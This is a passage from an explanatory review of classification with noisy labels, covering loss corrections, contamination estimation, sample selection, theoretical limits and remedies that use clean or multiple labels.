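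Let ρ₊ be the chance that a true positive has a negative label, and ρ₋ the chance that a true negative has a positive one. For a given score, let ℓ₊ be the loss if the case is positive and ℓ₋ the loss if it is negative. The program replaces the usual loss with

- [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ₊ − ρ₊ℓ₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) if the label is positive, and
- [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ₋ − ρ₋ℓ₊] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) if the label is negative.

Suppose ρ₊ is 0.3, ρ₋ is 0.1, ℓ₊ is 0.2 and ℓ₋ is 1.4. The corrected loss is −0.4 for a positive label and 1.6 for a negative one. A true positive keeps its label 70% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 1.6, or 0.2. A true negative keeps its label 90% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.9 × 1.6, or 1.4. Both averages match the losses clean labels would give.

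The correction requires more data. If 40% of the labels in each class are wrong, it divides by only 0.2, which magnifies chance variation in the sample.

Tewari and colleagues also give a simpler repair, which weights the two kinds of mistake differently. This is equivalent to moving the cut-off on the share of positive labels from one half to (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, or 40% in the example. If the flip rates are equal, the cut-off stays at one half and the program needs no correction. The rates were equal in one of their most striking results, on a standard artificial data set. With 40% of the labels flipped, an ordinary support vector machine with no correction was right 88.5% of the time, against 90.8% with clean labels. In all their experiments, they created the label errors by flipping labels at random within each class.

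Both repairs assume that everyone in a class has the same chance of a wrong label. In the earlier two-profile example, 40% of the people in profile A and 2% of those in profile B are members, and 30 of the 100 positive labels are wrong. Suppose the developer knows the exact average error rates, with 93% of members having no positive label and 0.003% of outsiders having one. If the errors are random, the correction recovers the true shares of 40% and 2%. If all 30 wrong positive labels are in profile B, the correction still gives 40% for A but estimates that 88% of the people in B are members.

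### Estimating the contamination share

Developers rarely know the flip rates, but they can sometimes estimate contamination from the data. If the wrong positives are a random draw from outsiders, the labeled positives are a mixture of members and ordinary outsiders. Developers can then estimate the contamination by finding a kind of case that occurs among outsiders but never among members.

Suppose no child gets a certain disease, 40% of people without it are children, and 12% of the labeled positives are children. Those children must all be false positives. Since children should make up 40% of the false positives, contamination is 12/40, or 30%. A program can estimate contamination without being told that children don't get the disease by finding the features that are rarest among labeled positives relative to people without the disease.

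The share of wrong positives can be identified only if the distribution of members is not itself a mixture that contains the outsiders' distribution, a condition Blanchard and colleagues call irreducibility. Without it, a wrong positive can't be distinguished from a true member who looks just like an outsider. The method treats both as errors, so it returns the largest contamination share compatible with the data. If the negative labels are contaminated too, the outsiders' distribution must also not be a mixture that contains the members' distribution, and the two contamination shares must add up to less than one.

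The two-profile example violates this condition because 190 of the 1,000 members fit neither profile and look like everyone else. If the 30 wrong labels are random, the method estimates contamination at about 43%. If they all come from profile B, it estimates 13%, and the labels that make up that 13% all belong to true members.

Blanchard and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated waveforms and on images of handwritten threes and eights, adding contamination at random. When 25% of the positives were wrong, its estimates were 28% for the waveforms and 26% for the digits. When 5% were wrong, it estimated 6% for both. An alternative based on predicted probabilities did much worse at 25% contamination, with estimates of 14% for the waveforms and 6% for the digits.

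One data set, the neutron and gamma-ray measurements, had real labeling errors. After the two kinds of particle were separated by flight time, the method estimated that 6.4% of the neutron sample and 1.0% of the gamma-ray sample were mislabeled. The true shares were unknown, so the only possible check was whether physics also predicts more errors in the neutron sample, and it does.

### Keeping one error rate under a limit

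A different assumption can replace irreducibility. In *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) first show that mixing a little of one class into the other, and adjusting the flip rates to compensate, leaves the observed data unchanged. To rule out such alternatives, they assume that the logarithm of the ratio between the classes' feature frequencies is a weighted sum of chosen features. The expectation–maximization algorithm can then estimate the flip rates and the true classes together.

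They aim to keep one kind of error within a limit, such as wrongly flagging at most 5% of outsiders, while missing as few members as possible. The table shows averages over 500 simulated data sets, each with 5,000 examples per label.

| Wrong labels in each class | Method | Outsiders flagged (limit 5%) | Members missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Ignore the errors | 1.7% | 45.9% |
| 5% | Older correction, given the true contamination | 3.9% | 31.9% |
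| 5% | New method | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| 10% | Ignore the errors | 0.6% | 62.2% |
| 10% | Older correction, given the true contamination | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| 10% | New method | 5.0% | 27.9% |

Ignoring the errors makes the classifier far too cautious. Some of the people labeled as outsiders are really members with high scores, so the program counts them as false alarms and raises the cut-off. Comparing the new method with the older correction is less straightforward, because the older one is designed to stay under the limit in 95% of samples and must leave a margin. The new method targets the limit itself, and it could exceed the limit when the data did not fit the assumed formula. In one simulation, it flagged about 6% of outsiders.

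Zhang and colleagues also used real satellite measurements of six types of land, but they added the label errors themselves. With about 17% of the training labels flipped at random, their method's combined error measure was 0.310, compared with 0.698 when they ignored the errors and 0.233 with clean labels. The method requires errors to be unrelated to the features within each class, and they describe feature-dependent errors as a challenge for future work.

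### Dropping examples that are hard to fit

Many methods for neural networks look for individual wrong labels instead of estimating flip rates. They rely on the tendency of networks to learn shared patterns before isolated exceptions. After some initial training, they rank the examples by loss and keep those with the lowest loss. Some methods discard the rest, while others, such as DivideMix, replace their labels with the network's predictions.

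Suppose a developer applies this to the two-profile example and drops the 30 positive labels with the highest loss. A program that has learned each group's labeled share has the highest loss on labeled people who fit neither profile, because labels are rarest in that group.

If the errors are random, about 43 labels fall in that group, 30 of them wrong. Dropping 30 of the 43 removes about 21 wrong labels and nine correct ones, which lowers contamination from 30% to 13%. The nine true members who lose their labels are the unusual ones, so the classifier trains on fewer examples of the people it already recognizes least reliably.

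If all the errors come from profile B, those labels have the lowest loss. The developer then drops the 13 correct labels outside both profiles and 17 correct labels from profile A. All 30 wrong labels remain, and contamination rises from 30% to 43%.

A better measure of fit would not change this. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many ways of detecting wrong labels in images and tables, with both artificial and real errors. In most settings, the best method averaged a model's predictions over the course of training and measured how far the recorded label's score was above or below that of the best alternative. This method still compares a label with a model that learned from the labels. The test also had each method flag exactly as many examples as the known error rate implied, which developers usually can't do.

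Real label errors have proved harder to handle than artificial ones in medicine. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* tested ten methods on seven image datasets, three of which had errors from clinical practice. The methods performed substantially worse under those errors and under high rates of artificial ones, and unequal class sizes made it harder to select correctly labeled examples. The paper proposes a remedy that includes a separate selection threshold for each class, which improved results on the datasets with real errors. Such thresholds can protect a rare class, but they don't protect unusual kinds of examples within a class.

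Tests with real label errors are becoming more common. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) modifies the loss so that wrong labels have less influence. It tests this approach on human labeling mistakes and a million clothing images with real label errors, as well as on three kinds of artificial error.

### Two targets, one set of labels

No improvement in these methods could recover the intended class in every case. In the two-profile example with all 30 wrong labels in profile B, the labels could have arisen in at least two ways.

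In one account, the target concept has 1,000 members, only ten of which are in B. The labeling rule marks 7% of the members and mistakenly marks 6.1% of the nonmembers in B, so contamination is 30%.

In the other case, the target concept is broader and includes everyone in B, so it has 1,490 members, and every label is correct. The rule marked 7% of the original 1,000 members and 6.1% of the other 490.

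Under both accounts, the data contain on average 56 labels in profile A, about 31 in B and 13 elsewhere. A program receives only the data, so it must treat the two cases alike. Yet flagging everyone in B would be entirely right under the broad concept and almost entirely wrong under the narrow one. More data would only make estimates of the same labeled shares more precise.

An algorithm can still choose between the two concepts by using a built-in assumption, for instance that contamination is low or that members of the class resemble one another. The choice then depends on that assumption, and the data cannot show whether it is right.

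### When ignoring the errors is nearly optimal

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what training can recover from noisy labels. For some kinds of case, the most common recorded label may differ from the most common true class. If this can happen for a share ε of all cases and there are two classes, no learning method can guarantee an error rate less than about ε/2 above the best possible, however many labels it has.

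Given enough data, a program that ignores the errors and fits the recorded labels provably comes within ε of the best possible error rate. Ignoring the errors is therefore "nearly optimal", meaning that no other method is guaranteed to do much better on every problem of this kind. If ε is large, the program's error rate may still be very high.

Training that ignores the label errors can reach the best possible accuracy only if the most common label is right for every kind of case. This can hold even at high error rates. With ten classes, just under 90% of the labels can be wrong if the errors are spread evenly over the other nine. Zhu and colleagues also show that even spreading is the only pattern that is safe for every possible set of classes. When the features fully determine the class, uneven errors are harmless too, as long as each class's own label stays the most common.

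These results concern overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of how well a classifier finds a rare class. In the two-profile example, the most accurate classifier flags nobody, so the errors in profile B are harmless by the theorem's standard, even though they put the wrong group at the top of the ranking.

Zhu and colleagues took features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to noisy labels with no correction. The labels for CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, contain real mistakes by human annotators.

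| Labels | Linear classifier, errors ignored | ProMix, a specialized method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator's labels | 98.7–98.8% | 97.4–97.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels (40% wrong) | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.2% | 73.8% |

Much of this success probably comes from the features. Zhu and colleagues note that accuracy depends on feature quality, and that a large network trained from scratch on the same labels overfitted the errors. Learning the features without the labels prevents this. The human errors were also fairly benign. Although 40% of the worst labels were wrong, Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most common label was misleading for at most about 4% of the images.

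### What outside information can do

**A small clean sample.** Choosing between classifiers takes fewer carefully checked labels than other uses of them. In the two-profile example, suppose one classifier flags everyone in B and another flags 500 people from A. Checking 50 of the people each one flags would find about one member of the intended class for the first classifier and 20 for the second.

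A developer can also use checked labels to correct the training data. If the developer checks 20 positive labels from each profile, all 20 from A will be right, but probably at most one from B will be. Multiplying each profile's labeled share by the proportion confirmed leaves A at 2.8% and cuts B from 6.1% to roughly 0.1%, so A ranks above B again. But checking positive labels can't reveal kinds of members that the labeling rule never marks. A random sample of the population could, but a sample of 1,000 people would include only one member on average.

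The checked labels must also follow the intended definition. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) studies what happens when these labels contain errors. Its simulations include ambiguous cases that mislead several coders at once. It also includes a test on real Wikipedia comments, which treats a reference panel's verdict as the truth because no better measure is available.

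**Several labeling rules.** If each person has three equally reliable labels, all better than chance, a developer can use how often the labels agree to work out the share of people who are members and the chances that a rule marks a member or an outsider. Two labels are not enough. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof of this by Liu and others. The method can identify even errors that depend on features if the developer applies it separately to people with the same features.

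Related results use other kinds of labels. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses the labels for other, correlated classes on the same example, though it assumes that label errors do not depend on the features. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) covers rules that narrow down the class without naming it, provided the rules can be divided into three sufficiently informative groups.

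As with reviewers, this works only if the rules' errors are independent among people with the same features. It fails if, say, three agencies' rules all count civil defense workers as fighters.

*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) gives each label a score for how likely it is to be correct. This helps if annotators know which cases are doubtful. But an officer who applies a loose definition without hesitation will report high confidence in a wrong label.

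**Separate labels for subgroups.** *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) says that feature-dependent error rates are usually considered impossible to identify from the data, but proves that they can be identified if one can recover the part of the features that causes the errors. A developer could make this much easier by recording why each case got its label. If the training file listed "fighter", "police officer" and "civil defense worker" separately instead of as "operative", the developer could train on fighters alone, or change the definition later without collecting new labels. The developer could also label X-rays of collapsed lungs by whether a chest drain is present. Someone still has to decide which subgroups belong to the target concept.
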